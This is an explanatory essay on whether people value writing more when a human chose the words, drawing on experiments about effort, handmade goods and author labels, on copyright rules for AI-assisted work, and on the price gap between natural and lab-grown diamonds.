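# Do readers value a text more when a person chose the words?

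## What does it mean to value how a text was made?

People often care about how a thing was made as well as what it is like. Jewellery buyers distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, collectors distinguish a painting from a perfect copy, and someone who receives a love letter usually wants to know who wrote it. Writing became a similar case in the 2020s, when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to produce poems and stories that readers often cannot tell from human work. Psychologists and economists now study whether readers value a text more when they believe a person chose its words. A reader who values a thing for how it was made, beyond any difference in the thing itself, has a process preference.

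Suppose two printings of a short poem are identical except that one title page credits a poet and the other credits an AI model. A reader offers twelve dollars for the poet's printing and eight for the other. The four-dollar difference must come from what the reader believes about where the words came from. Such a belief can affect the price in three ways.

### Three routes from origin to value

The simplest explanation is quality inference, in which the reader uses a poem's origin to guess how good it is. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* notes that shoppers may similarly overvalue an expensive item because they take its price as a sign of quality. A reader who reasons this way has no particular attachment to poets, so the four-dollar difference would disappear if the reader were convinced that the AI model's poem was just as good.

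Origin can also change the experience of reading. The best-known demonstration of this kind of effect is an experiment with beer. Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, asked pub customers to compare ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. The Association for Psychological Science's *Strange Brew* reports that nearly 400 customers took part at two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some never learned about the vinegar, some learned before tasting, and some learned after tasting but before giving their verdict. Only those who knew before tasting differed significantly from the blind tasters. This suggests that the knowledge changed the taste, because mere dislike of the idea of vinegar in beer should have lowered both informed groups' opinion of the brew.

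That conclusion is less well supported than its fame suggests. Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, ran a similar experiment with full-strength and diluted lemonade and found very weak support for it, and only among men. Williams also pointed out that a drinker who expects vinegar may swallow fast to avoid tasting it. Likewise, a reader who sees an AI model's name on a poem may skim it.

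In the remaining case, process preference, the reader values the origin directly. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, discusses a Google commercial in which a father uses the company's AI model, Gemini, to compose his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Viewers objected so strongly that Google withdrew the advertisement. Yet nobody expects a child's fan letter to be well written, and Chiang observes that the girl's own version would probably have looked like countless others. What matters to the athlete is that the girl meant it. (One could answer that the athlete values the letter only as evidence of the girl's feelings. Even so, the evidence lies in who wrote the letter, and better wording would not replace it.)

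The value of the poem to the reader is then a sum:

$$V = Q + E + P$$

$Q$ is what the reader expects from the words, given a guess at their quality. $E$ is what knowing the origin adds to the experience of reading, or takes away from it. $P$ is what the reader would give for the origin alone. The gap between the two printings splits in the same way:

$$V_{poet} - V_{AI} = (Q_{poet} - Q_{AI}) + (E_{poet} - E_{AI}) + (P_{poet} - P_{AI})$$

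If a reader would pay four dollars more for poems written by a person, the price alone doesn't show why. The reader may only be guessing that those poems are better, or may be willing to pay the full four dollars for a human author even after conceding that the poems are equally good and equally pleasant to read.

The plus signs are a simplification, because one belief can change two terms at once. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) gave people identical wines with different price cues and found that the cues changed how pleasant the wine tasted. A high price can therefore raise both the guess about quality and the enjoyment. Something similar may happen with literary style. According to *The human-authorship halo* (2025), an author label affects which text evaluators pick, which criteria they apply and how they apply them. It is hard to tell whether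 the label has changed an evaluator's guess about the text's quality or their experience of reading it.

Chiang's reasoning conflates two of the terms. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang imagines a machine that makes a new, moving image each time someone presses a button. Chiang doubts that anyone could respond to each image with rapture, because knowing that another is a button-press away would make them all seem disposable, and concludes that the value of art does not lie solely in the object. The thought experiment supports a change in $E$, but a viewer could lose the rapture without valuing human making as such. It also fails to separate two facts about the machine, that no person made the images and that the supply is endless. A human painter who could produce a thousand pictures an hour might cause the same boredom.

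### How researchers measure the difference

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without being told who or what wrote them. This comes close to measuring how they judge the words alone, but people still guess at the author. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said which ones a human had made. The median respondent got 60% right, against 50% for guessing. Respondents were also 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, with the respondent and the picture held constant. Perhaps they liked it because they thought a person had made it, or thought a person had made it because they liked it. The data cannot fully separate these explanations, but in both cases people formed beliefs about origin without labels.

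In a fixed-text design, everyone reads the same words and only the stated author differs, as with the two printings. The philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose data Chen and colleagues reanalysed, used both methods in one experiment with ten poems, half of them AI-generated. They told one group that human poets had written all ten, told another that AI had generated all ten, and told a third nothing. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the belief, because both read the same poems. A label penalty is a fall in ratings or prices when readers are told that AI wrote the text.

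The design depends on readers noticing the label. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a fixed-text experiment with short fiction, 14% of participants could not recall the stated author, although they had seen the label immediately before reading. A small label penalty can therefore mean that readers do not care who wrote the text, or that some were not paying attention. A fixed-text design on its own also measures only the total gap, because changing the stated author can change $Q$, $E$ and $P$ together. Isolating one of them takes a more elaborate experiment.

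Ratings are also weak evidence because readers give up nothing to make them. A reader can give the poet's printing six points out of seven and never buy a poem. Economists prefer to ask about willingness to pay, the most a person would give up, in money or time, to get something. This differs from the price, since someone who buys the poem for eight dollars might have paid twelve. The sale shows only that the poem was worth at least eight dollars to them.

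People asked outright for the most they would pay may overstate it out of bravado or understate it as if haggling. An incentivised choice avoids this by giving the answer real consequences that make honesty the best strategy. In one common version, the reader names a maximum price for a poem and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The reader buys the poem at the drawn price only if it is no higher than the maximum. Suppose the poem is worth eight dollars to the reader. A reader who names twelve might have to buy it for eleven, and one who names five might miss the chance to buy it for six. Since the stated maximum never sets the price, the reader gains nothing by misstating it.

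### Human authorship and effort are different things

Readers may care whether a person chose the words of a text, however hard the choosing was. People who argue about label penalties often leave this possibility out when they frame the question as "effort or quality", where readers either reward the labour behind a text or take labour as a sign that the text is good (psychologists call the second habit the effort heuristic). A friend who writes a note in ten seconds still chooses every word. Someone who spends a week generating hundreds of AI drafts of a poem and picking the best puts in far more effort, but is much less of an author because they didn't compose any of the lines.

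Chiang's New Yorker essay is the best-known case for the importance of human choices, and it contains an argument about each of these things. The argument about authorship starts from the generalisation that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer makes a choice with almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices. A person who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the AI model has to fill in the rest. According to Chiang, it does so by averaging the choices of other writers, which gives bland prose, or by imitating one writer, which gives derivative prose. Chiang says the small choices matter as much as the large ones. Replacing every sentence of a thriller with another that means the same would probably make the book less entertaining.

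Chiang's argument about effort applies to all writing, including e-mails and business reports. Chiang holds that a text deserves a reader's attention only if its writer put effort into it, but accepts that effort does not guarantee a good result. One of Chiang's examples is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with the image generator DALL-E 2 to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang is willing to call someone who works like this an artist, but finds it harder to picture the equivalent for a novel. A year later, in Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang still could not see how AI would help writers do good work. A writer's medium is sentences, and Chiang did not know what a technology that gave writers more control over them would look like.

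Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objects that artists have often given up choices on purpose. A famous Dada collage was made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and writers such as Samuel Beckett and Jackson Mac Low used chance to compose texts. Critics once mocked Manet and Monet because their canvases took less labour than academic painting. Chiang partly answers this objection in the interview with Erickson, where he says that Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, a Chinese divination text, but still had to write the novel. That answer works for plots but not for a poem whose words come from a chance procedure, and there Wong seems right that the number of choices cannot decide what counts as art. The reader with the two printings does not need a definition of art, though, and may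 value words more when a person chose them, even if chance can also produce a masterpiece.

### What "a person chose the words" can mean

Some cases fall between writing a text and asking for one to be written, and institutions have had to decide which of them count as human authorship. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a "Human Authored" mark for books. Its *Human Authored FAQ* permits word-level spelling and grammar corrections but not AI rewriting of full sentences. For copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) requires that a human author determine "sufficient expressive elements" of the work.

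| What the person does | Source of the wording | "Human Authored" mark | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composes every word | Person | Yes | Yes |
| Composes, then accepts word-level corrections from software | Person, almost entirely | Yes | Yes |
| Composes from a plot and characters that AI developed | Person | Outside the mark's spirit | Yes, for the person's own expression |
| Writes a draft and has AI rewrite whole sentences | Both | No | Where the person's work remains perceptible |
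| Substantially edits an AI draft | Both | No, if more than a trifling amount of AI text remains | For creative modifications |
| Picks one AI draft out of many | AI model | No | No |
| Writes a prompt and takes the result | AI model | No | No |

The person who picks among drafts is the hard case, because picking takes judgment and sometimes a lot of time. According to *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe, some people who commented on the Copyright Office's inquiry defended "authorship by adoption", the idea that choosing the output that best matches one's vision should count as authorship. The Office disagreed. In a passage that the National Law Review quotes, it compares repeated prompting to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the person more results to choose from but no more control over what any of them contains. On this reasoning, the effort of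 prompting repeatedly does not make someone an author.

Ordinary readers may not make the same distinctions. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text, then told them that AI had generated or edited some share of it, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to rate the author again. The higher the share, the further their opinions of the author fell. But in experiments that the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes, presenting a story as a human-AI collaboration did not reliably soften readers' bias. The two results may be compatible, because Nakano and colleagues gave a percentage and highlighted the supposedly AI-made sentences, whereas "collaboration" could describe almost any mix of human and AI work.

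Fang, Wen and Lee come closer to separating authorship from effort in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). They gave 727 people in the United States short descriptions of someone writing with AI, some from the reader's side and some from the writer's, and asked whether the writer ought to disclose it. The descriptions varied how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the AI model, how much of the model's text the writer kept unchanged, and whether the writer could have produced comparable work alone. From the reader's side, deliberate steering cut the odds of a "yes" by about 70%, the ability to produce comparable work alone cut them by about half, and using the AI text nearly verbatim multiplied them by about 2.6. Effort made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval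 from 45% lower odds to 62% higher. A further limit is that they asked about disclosure, not value, and a reader may want to know how a writer used AI without being willing to pay more for a text written without it.

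## Do people value effort and handwork for their own sake?

Psychologists had studied how people respond to effort for two decades before Fang and colleagues asked about it, mostly using objects made without AI. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) began this research with *The effort heuristic*, which reports three experiments on a poem, two paintings and some medieval armour. In each experiment, groups judged identical objects and differed only in how many hours they were told the maker had worked. The maker was always a person, so the experiments varied effort but not human authorship.

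### Hours of work as a clue to quality

In the poem experiment, Kruger and colleagues told some readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on the poem and told others 18 hours. The readers rated how much they liked the poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Those who were told 18 hours gave it higher ratings and a higher price.

Readers seem to have used effort to guess at quality, but the ratings alone can't confirm this because Kruger and colleagues combined liking and quality into one score. A higher score could mean that readers thought the poem was better or just that they enjoyed it more. The price estimates are better evidence, because readers had to estimate what an editor would pay. A reader who loves laboured poems has no reason to raise that estimate unless they think editors share the taste.

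Kruger and colleagues' next experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26 hours, and the other half heard the reverse. Everyone rated each painting and then compared the two directly. People preferred *12 Lines*, and thought it worth more money, when they believed it had taken longer. When they believed *Big Abstract* had taken longer, they tended to favour that one, though less clearly.

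Some of these participants called themselves art experts, and they relied on the hours as much as the novices did. This counts slightly against the idea that people use hours to guess at quality, since someone who can judge a painting by looking at it should need that clue less. The result could still fit that idea if the self-described experts were not much better judges, or if abstract paintings are hard even for experts to judge. It would also fit the idea that people value effort for its own sake, since expertise need not weaken that preference.

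The armour experiment gives the best evidence that people use effort to guess at quality. Kruger and colleagues asked participants to rate pictures of medieval arms and armour. For the last piece, they told half the participants that the blacksmith had worked for 110 hours and the other half that the work had taken 15. They also showed some people a clear picture of the piece and others a blurred one. People gave higher ratings when they heard the longer time, and the effect was larger when the picture was blurred.

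A simple model shows why the blur matters. Suppose a participant gets an impression $x$ of the armour's quality from the picture, and also has an expectation $m$ based on the hours of work. A sensible estimate of the quality is a weighted average:

$$\hat{q} = w x + (1 - w) m$$

The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the picture is sharp and lower when it is blurred. If the participant's rating also includes a direct liking for labour, $P$, the gap between the two groups is

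$$\text{gap} = (1 - w)(m_{110} - m_{15}) + (P_{110} - P_{15})$$

If the extra hours raise the expected quality by two points on a ten-point scale, the guess about quality adds 0.4 points to the gap for a sharp picture ($w = 0.8$) and 1.4 points for a blurred one ($w = 0.3$). A direct liking for the blacksmith's labour would add the same amount in both cases, because the hours worked are the same. The larger gap for the blurred picture therefore matches the prediction of quality inference, though a taste for effort might still account for a constant part of the gap.

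Effort is often a reasonable clue to quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that paintings and books that took a long time are usually better, all else being equal, although a moment of inspiration can produce something excellent quickly. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003) concluded from the experiments that audiences probably overvalue difficult works of high culture and undervalue accessible ones such as the sitcom *Seinfeld*. But that follows only if audiences treat effort as evidence of quality. Someone who simply likes knowing that a painter worked hard on a painting makes no mistake by paying more for it. Researchers do not always distinguish between valuing effort as evidence and valuing it for its own sake. *Struggle Premium* (2026), on effort and AI-generated art, defines the effort heuristic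 as inferring both "quality and worth" from labour.

### Where the effect weakens

The poem experiment, the closest of the three to the question of what readers value, has not replicated well. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the work, by Ziano and colleagues (2023), and records its outcome as mixed. They recruited people through MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and confirmed the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar site, and the results were again mixed.

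This could be because people who judged the paintings saw two figures, 4 hours and 26 hours, and could compare them, while people who judged the poem saw only one. Most of them probably had no idea whether 4 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. If so, effort may affect readers mainly when something invites a comparison. Ziano and colleagues did not repeat the armour experiment, so the evidence that effort matters more when quality is hard to see still comes from the original study.

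People also hold conflicting beliefs about what effort means. Kruger and colleagues mention that critics attacked Jackson Pollock for producing paintings that "anyone could have done". The complaint might be that he worked too little or that he had too little talent, and these conflict because a talented painter may need less time. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, ran two experiments on this ambiguity. In one, they presented participants with either the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent. In the other, they only changed the order of the questions, so that participants judged either the quality of the work or the artist's talent first. In both experiments, participants took high effort as a sign of high quality only when they had in mind the idea that art takes effort.

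A fixed liking for labour doesn't easily explain that pattern. The artist worked equally hard in both cases, and only the participants' theory about what hard work implies changed. The hours behind a poem could therefore count against it. A reader who thinks poetry comes from a natural gift may take 18 hours of work on a poem as a sign that the poet lacks it.

### Handmade goods and love

Kruger and colleagues compared more human work with less, whereas a label such as "handmade" distinguishes a person's work from a machine's. The preference for a person's work seems to have less to do with quality. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies that varied whether a product was presented as handmade or machine-made. Schreier recalls in an interview with handWERK, a German-language publication, that the team had noticed firms giving handmade goods prominence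 again. They suspected that the label helped sales and wanted to learn what it makes buyers think of.

Fuchs and colleagues found that people were more attracted to handmade products than to machine-made ones, and that an important reason was the belief that handmade products symbolically "contain love". This belief still played a role when they controlled for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride, which might also explain the appeal of handmade products.

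Such controls have a known weakness. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the word "handmade", but not who believes that a product contains love. A buyer who already likes a bar of soap for another reason may agree more readily that it contains love, and a statistical estimate would then overstate how much of the label's effect is due to that belief. The same problem affects mediation analysis in general, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable such as a belief.

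Fuchs and colleagues also varied the reason for buying, which produced two results that do not depend on that estimate. People were more inclined to buy the handmade version than the machine-made one when the gift was for someone they loved, but not when it was for a more distant recipient. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. If buyers had valued "handmade" mainly as a sign of good workmanship, those who wanted the best performance should have paid at least as much for it.

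The handmade effect is therefore better evidence than any of the effort experiments that people value how a thing is made. But they seem to prefer things made by someone who cares, and long hours matter only as far as they suggest care. *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, reports that the effect held even when customers did not know who had made the product.

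The gift studies may have measured what buyers expected the recipient to like, rather than what the buyers themselves valued. Someone who doesn't care whether soap is handmade might still pay more for handmade soap as a gift for a sister who loves handmade things. The sister, in turn, may prize handmade soap because she expects it to be better.

Some buyers prefer the machine-made version. Song (2023) argues that people who feel they lack control over their lives want to feel that their possessions are fully theirs, and that handcrafting weakens this sense of ownership. For them, a handmade label can lower a product's appeal. Haste also seems to matter. In research led by the doctoral student Tuba Degirmenci, stories about how a product was made appealed to shoppers who took their time over a gift (Queensland University of Technology [QUT], 2025). Degirmenci advises leaving such details out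 when shoppers are in a hurry. These findings are evidence against a universal preference for handwork, but many people could still have that preference and sometimes set it aside.

Researchers have proposed more explanations for the appeal of handmade products than any one study could test. *Handmade as a Competitive Edge* (2024), a review of the field, lists naturalness, uniqueness, quality, effort, love and a sense of ownership. A preference for naturalness also concerns origin, but it extends to things nobody made, such as mined diamonds. Most of the others are at least partly beliefs about what the product is like, so a buyer who holds them is still inferring the product's qualities from how it was made.

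### Veblen's spoon

The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that people admire handwork because it is expensive. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he compares a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten to twenty dollars at the time, with a machine-made aluminium spoon that was worth ten to twenty cents and worked about as well. To test whether people prefer the silver spoon for its beauty, Veblen imagines that a close inspection reveals it to be an imitation that only a trained eye could detect. He expects the owner's satisfaction, including the pleasure of looking at the spoon, to fall at once by eighty or ninety per cent. The spoon looks the same as before, so most of that pleasure cannot have come from its looks. Veblen concludes that much of the pleasure people take in the beauty of costly things is pleasure in their cost.

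Veblen extends the argument to books. Machine work is more regular than handwork, so small irregularities become signs of expense, and people with money learn to find them beautiful. Veblen criticizes, among others, the Kelmscott Press, founded by the designer William Morris, which printed books in heavy black-letter type with obsolete spelling and bound them in limp vellum. A cheap modern edition would have been more convenient for someone who only wanted to read the words.

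Veblen's spoon example works like a fixed-text design, except that he made up the result, including the figure of eighty or ninety per cent. The owner was also deceived, and some of the lost pleasure may be annoyance at that. A fairer comparison would be between the hand-wrought spoon and an identical one that its owner had knowingly bought as machine-made. Even with a measured result and that comparison, Veblen's owner would value hand labour only as one way to make a spoon expensive, not for its own sake or as a sign of quality.

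The obvious reply is that people admire labour apart from its cost. A scarf that a grandmother knits from leftover wool costs almost nothing and doesn't display wealth, yet her grandchildren may keep it for decades. The gift studies also support this reply. Fuchs and colleagues found that handmade gifts had an advantage only when they were for loved ones. Veblen could explain why a rich host buys hand-wrought spoons for guests to notice, but this pattern needs another explanation, because someone who wants to display expense also has good reason to do so with a client or a new acquaintance, perhaps more than with a husband or a mother.

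Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*, found that people prefer human over robotic labour more strongly for goods that express who they are than for goods they buy mainly for their function. Granulo and colleagues explain this by uniqueness, although the finding seems at first to favour Veblen because expressive goods are also the ones that other people notice. In their explanation, people care more about having something distinctive when a product expresses their identity, and they associate human labour more than robotic labour with distinctive products.

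On that account, the buyer is partly guessing how distinctive the product is, rather than how well it works. A robot that made every item slightly different could in principle satisfy the same buyer. So the experiments show that people prefer human labour, but not that they want it for its own sake. Uniqueness also works differently for texts, because two hand-thrown mugs differ from each other while a thousand copies of a poem contain the same words. A reader who wants something distinctive has to find it in the wording, which is identical in a fixed-text experiment.

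### Admiring effort that produces nothing extra

To show that people value effort itself, an experiment has to add effort without adding anything else. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) collect evidence that effort can add value, although economists have usually assumed that having to work for a product makes it worth less. People value furniture they assembled themselves more than identical ready-made furniture, and they are more willing to give to a charity when they expect giving to take effort. These findings concern people's own effort, whereas a reader who pays extra for a poem that took more work is rewarding someone else's.

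*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments, with 5,502 participants, on how people judge the effort of others in paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Participants rated people who tried harder as more moral, and in most of the experiments also gave them more money, even when the extra effort produced no more output, quality or economic value.

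One of the experiments describes two factory workers, Justin and Mark. Each makes about six widgets an hour, 96% of which work, and each widget sells for $4.00. Both men work as fast as they can, but Justin finds the work easy and Mark finds it hard. Mark's widgets are no better and Justin is not holding back, which rules out the usual reasons for preferring the harder worker. Tissot and Roth later reused the description in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*.

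Participants in the original experiment nonetheless thought more highly of Mark. They rated him 0.42 standard deviations above the other man on "core goodness", which covers traits such as honesty and kindness, and 0.76 above him on "value commitment", which covers traits such as dedication. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average.) The gap in value commitment is not very surprising, since a man who struggles through hard work seems dedicated almost by definition. It is more surprising that the struggle also made Mark seem kinder or more honest.

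This result has held up better than the one about the poem. An earlier experiment in the series found gaps of 0.60 standard deviations in the United States, 0.71 in South Korea and 0.38 in France. For *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, Tissot and Roth then recruited 973 people in Germany and Mexico and kept 682 for the analysis. Participants in both countries rated Mark above Justin, though by different margins, and older people did not admire his effort more than younger people did. They excluded anyone who did not rate Mark's work as more effortful than Justin's. This is a sensible check that people understood the story, but it probably inflated the result a little, because it also removed some people who did not notice Mark's extra effort.

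The evidence about money is less clear. In the peer reviews that accompany Fillon (2025), *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*, Celniker called the replication's findings on how much pay the men deserved "a little perplexing", and suggested that cultures may differ in how much morality counts when people choose whom to work with. The earlier evidence also came only from judgments of men, mostly in the workplace, as *See me, judge me, pay me* notes.

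Celniker and colleagues think these participants treat effort as a sign of character. Someone who keeps going when the work is hard will probably also keep going when a partner needs help, and participants in two of the experiments did prefer the harder worker as a partner. Effort would then matter as evidence about the person, rather than about the product or for its own sake. Two other sets of experiments that Tissot and Roth describe support this reading. Bigman and Tamir (2016) found that effort made good people seem better and bad people seem worse. If people simply liked effort, a thief who worked hard at stealing should have gained some credit for it. Berry and Lucas (2022) found that admiration levels off once effort becomes excessive, as when someone who has found a wallet goes back to the same spot three days in a row to look for its owner.

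The comparison between Justin and Mark is a good answer to Veblen, because Mark's struggle costs nobody extra money and displays nobody's wealth. It is a weaker guide to what a reader would pay for a poem, because participants judged the two workers and didn't choose between their widgets. They might think Mark is the better man, and even want the factory to pay him more, without preferring his widget.

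## What does the price of laboratory-grown diamonds show?

Diamond buyers, unlike the people who judged Justin and Mark, choose between products and spend their own money. A mined diamond costs nearly six times as much as a laboratory-grown one of the same size, cut and clarity. That difference looks like a large premium for origin alone, and it might suggest that readers would also value human writing more because of its origin.

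### What differs between the stones

Natural and laboratory-grown diamonds are both crystals of carbon. A natural diamond forms deep underground over a billion years or more. A factory can make one in a few weeks, either by squeezing carbon at high temperature or by depositing it from a gas onto a thin slice of diamond. Sally Magaña, a scientist at the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), the leading grading body, told TIME that the two kinds have "essentially the same physical, optical, and chemical properties".

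A laboratory can still tell grown diamonds from natural ones, so the two are not quite identical. In SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026), Michael Cohen of the Diamond Certification Laboratory of Australia says that neither a microscope nor a shop's countertop tester is enough. Jewellers rely on a certificate or a tiny laser inscription on the stone's edge. Without those, a laboratory has to look for traces of how the crystal grew. In most natural diamonds, for instance, nitrogen atoms have had time to gather into clusters, which rarely happens in the few weeks it takes to grow a diamond in a laboratory. NPR's *Lab-grown diamonds come into their own* (2016) describes a machine that tested and sorted stones the size of poppy seeds at about two seconds and 8 cents each.

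The US Federal Trade Commission defines a diamond by its composition and physical properties, and separately asks sellers to disclose its origin. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) describe a diamond as essentially pure crystallised carbon with a certain hardness, density and refractive index. The Commission removed the word "natural" from this definition in 2018, National Jeweler reported. A factory-made stone therefore counts as a diamond, but the seller should put a phrase such as "laboratory-grown" immediately before the word "diamond" and make it equally prominent. The guides are not binding, but the Commission can act against a seller who ignores them if it proves that the sales claim was unfair or deceptive.

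In September 2026 CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation, backed the harsher word "synthetic" as the preferred term, reversing its 2010 acceptance of "laboratory-grown", according to IDEX's *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns*. Russia had already joined Belgium and France in requiring "synthetic", as Bates reported in *Russia Requires Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"*. Dybis reported in the trade magazine JCK that a group promoting laboratory-grown stones called CIBJO's advice "biased and deceptive". Both sides agree on the chemistry, but presumably expect the word to affect what buyers will pay.

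### Ten years of prices

The price figures below are analysts' estimates of American retail prices for a one-carat stone, not official statistics. Paul Zimnisky, an independent diamond analyst, gave SBS News the figures for 2016 and one pair for 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges* reports the other pair, which comes from the data firm Tenoris.

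| Year and analyst | Natural | Laboratory-grown | Gap | Laboratory price as a share of natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Zimnisky | $9,380 | $7,820 | $1,560 | 83% |
| 2026, Zimnisky | $4,900 | about $850 | about $4,050 | 17% |
| 2026, Tenoris | $4,661 | $792 | $3,869 | 17% |

Laboratory-grown and natural diamonds have both fallen in price, but laboratory-grown ones have fallen much further. According to Fortune (2025), laboratory-grown stones cost 74% less in January 2025 than in 2020, while the price of natural stones had fallen 26% in two years. Natural prices had peaked in 2022.

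Meanwhile, buyers switched to laboratory-grown diamonds. The wedding website The Knot found that six in ten engaged American couples chose one in 2025, more than three times the share in its 2020 survey. *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026* (Lemick, 2026) gives a lower figure, based on newly appraised rings in the records of one company, BriteCo. Neither source covers a random sample of couples, but both put the share above half.

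The price gap between natural and laboratory-grown diamonds is not a good measure of how much buyers care about natural origin. The gap more than doubled between 2016 and 2026, yet in those years most couples stopped paying for natural origin.

### Why the gap widened

The simplest explanation for the wider gap is that factories got better at making diamonds and now make many more. The Jerusalem Post puts the output of jewellery-quality stones at about six million carats in 2020 and more than 60 million in 2025. Anyone with enough money can buy another reactor, whereas a mining company cannot open a new deposit at will. One factory's one-carat stone is also as good as another's, so a seller who charges much more than the cost of supplying it will lose customers to a rival.

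Competition of this kind pushes the price down towards the cost of production, however much people like the product. IDEX's *Capturing Value from an $11 Lab Grown Carat* reports the analyst Edahn Golan's estimate that a carat of rough laboratory-grown diamond costs $10.85 to produce. On Golan's figures, the price could still fall further. Growing and cutting the stones cost about $2 billion in 2025, and the diamonds in the finished jewellery sold for about $12.4 billion, although some of the difference covers dealers' and shops' costs. JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Show Signs of Stabilizing* reported in July 2026 that prices were still falling, but more slowly.

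The price of drinking water is low for the same reason, and nobody concludes from it that people are indifferent to water.

### What a buyer's choice reveals

A buyer's choice is more informative than the gap. Let $w$ be the most that a buyer would add to the price to get a natural stone instead of an otherwise identical laboratory-grown one. A buyer who can afford both chooses the natural stone when

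$$w \geq p_{natural} - p_{lab}$$

The gap on the right is the same for everyone, while $w$ differs between buyers. Suppose six of ten buyers would pay $500 extra for a natural stone and the other four would pay $6,000 extra. The average is $2,700. With a gap of $4,050, six buy laboratory-grown stones and four buy natural ones. If a better reactor then cuts the laboratory price by $400, the gap grows to $4,450, but all ten still buy the same stones and care about origin as much as before.

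The price gap is therefore the minimum value of natural origin to buyers who stay with natural stones, and the maximum to those who switch. A couple who save roughly $4,000 by choosing a laboratory-grown stone value natural origin at less than that, but they might value it at $3,500 or at nothing.

A mined origin might even lower a diamond's value to some buyers. Lauren Kay of The Knot told Fortune (2025) that couples choose laboratory-grown stones partly for ethical reasons, and some buyers want a diamond that did not come from a mine. These buyers also care how a diamond was produced, but they prefer the cheaper stone, so their purchases look the same as those of people who only want to save money.

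Many buyers who switch to laboratory-grown diamonds do not save money. Alexander Lacik, then chief executive of the jewellery company Pandora, told Fortune (2024) that engagement-ring customers were spending about as much as before and getting a much larger stone. Their choice shows that they prefer the extra size to natural origin. The choice of a couple with $1,000 to spend shows very little about their preferences, because they could not have afforded the natural one-carat stone.

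### Why some people still pay more

Some buyers still pay thousands of dollars extra for a natural stone. Readers may take a text's origin as a clue to its quality, but that explanation is weaker for diamonds because buyers can compare stones by size, cut, colour and clarity. If anything, judging quality by origin would now favour laboratory-grown stones. Their quality is so uniform that in 2025 the GIA revised its grading to sort them only into "premium" and "standard". At least four other motives could explain the extra payment, and only one of them is a liking for natural origin.

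Scarcity is probably part of the appeal of natural diamonds. Diamond World's *Diamond Market Splits as Mid-Tier Natural Stones Face Pressure* reports that smaller natural stones face competition from laboratory-grown ones, while larger, finer ones show signs of holding up. This pattern fits a taste for things that few people can own. It doesn't obviously follow from a liking for natural origin, since a small natural diamond is just as natural as a large one. We could tell the two motives apart if miners found an enormous new deposit, because the stones would still be natural but no longer rare.

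Buyers may also want to show how much they spent, as Veblen thought. A natural diamond no longer shows this well, because nobody can tell it from a laboratory-grown one across a dinner table. SBS News reported on social media posts in which some owners worry that others will assume their ring is laboratory-grown. Axios' *Some people are judging your diamond ring* (2024) describes critics who press owners to say which kind they have. Cheap large stones have also made size a poor sign of wealth, which should reduce what people buying for display will pay for natural ones. Natural diamond prices have fallen, which fits this explanation, though Fortune also attributes the fall to inflation, fewer marriage proposals and weak demand in China.

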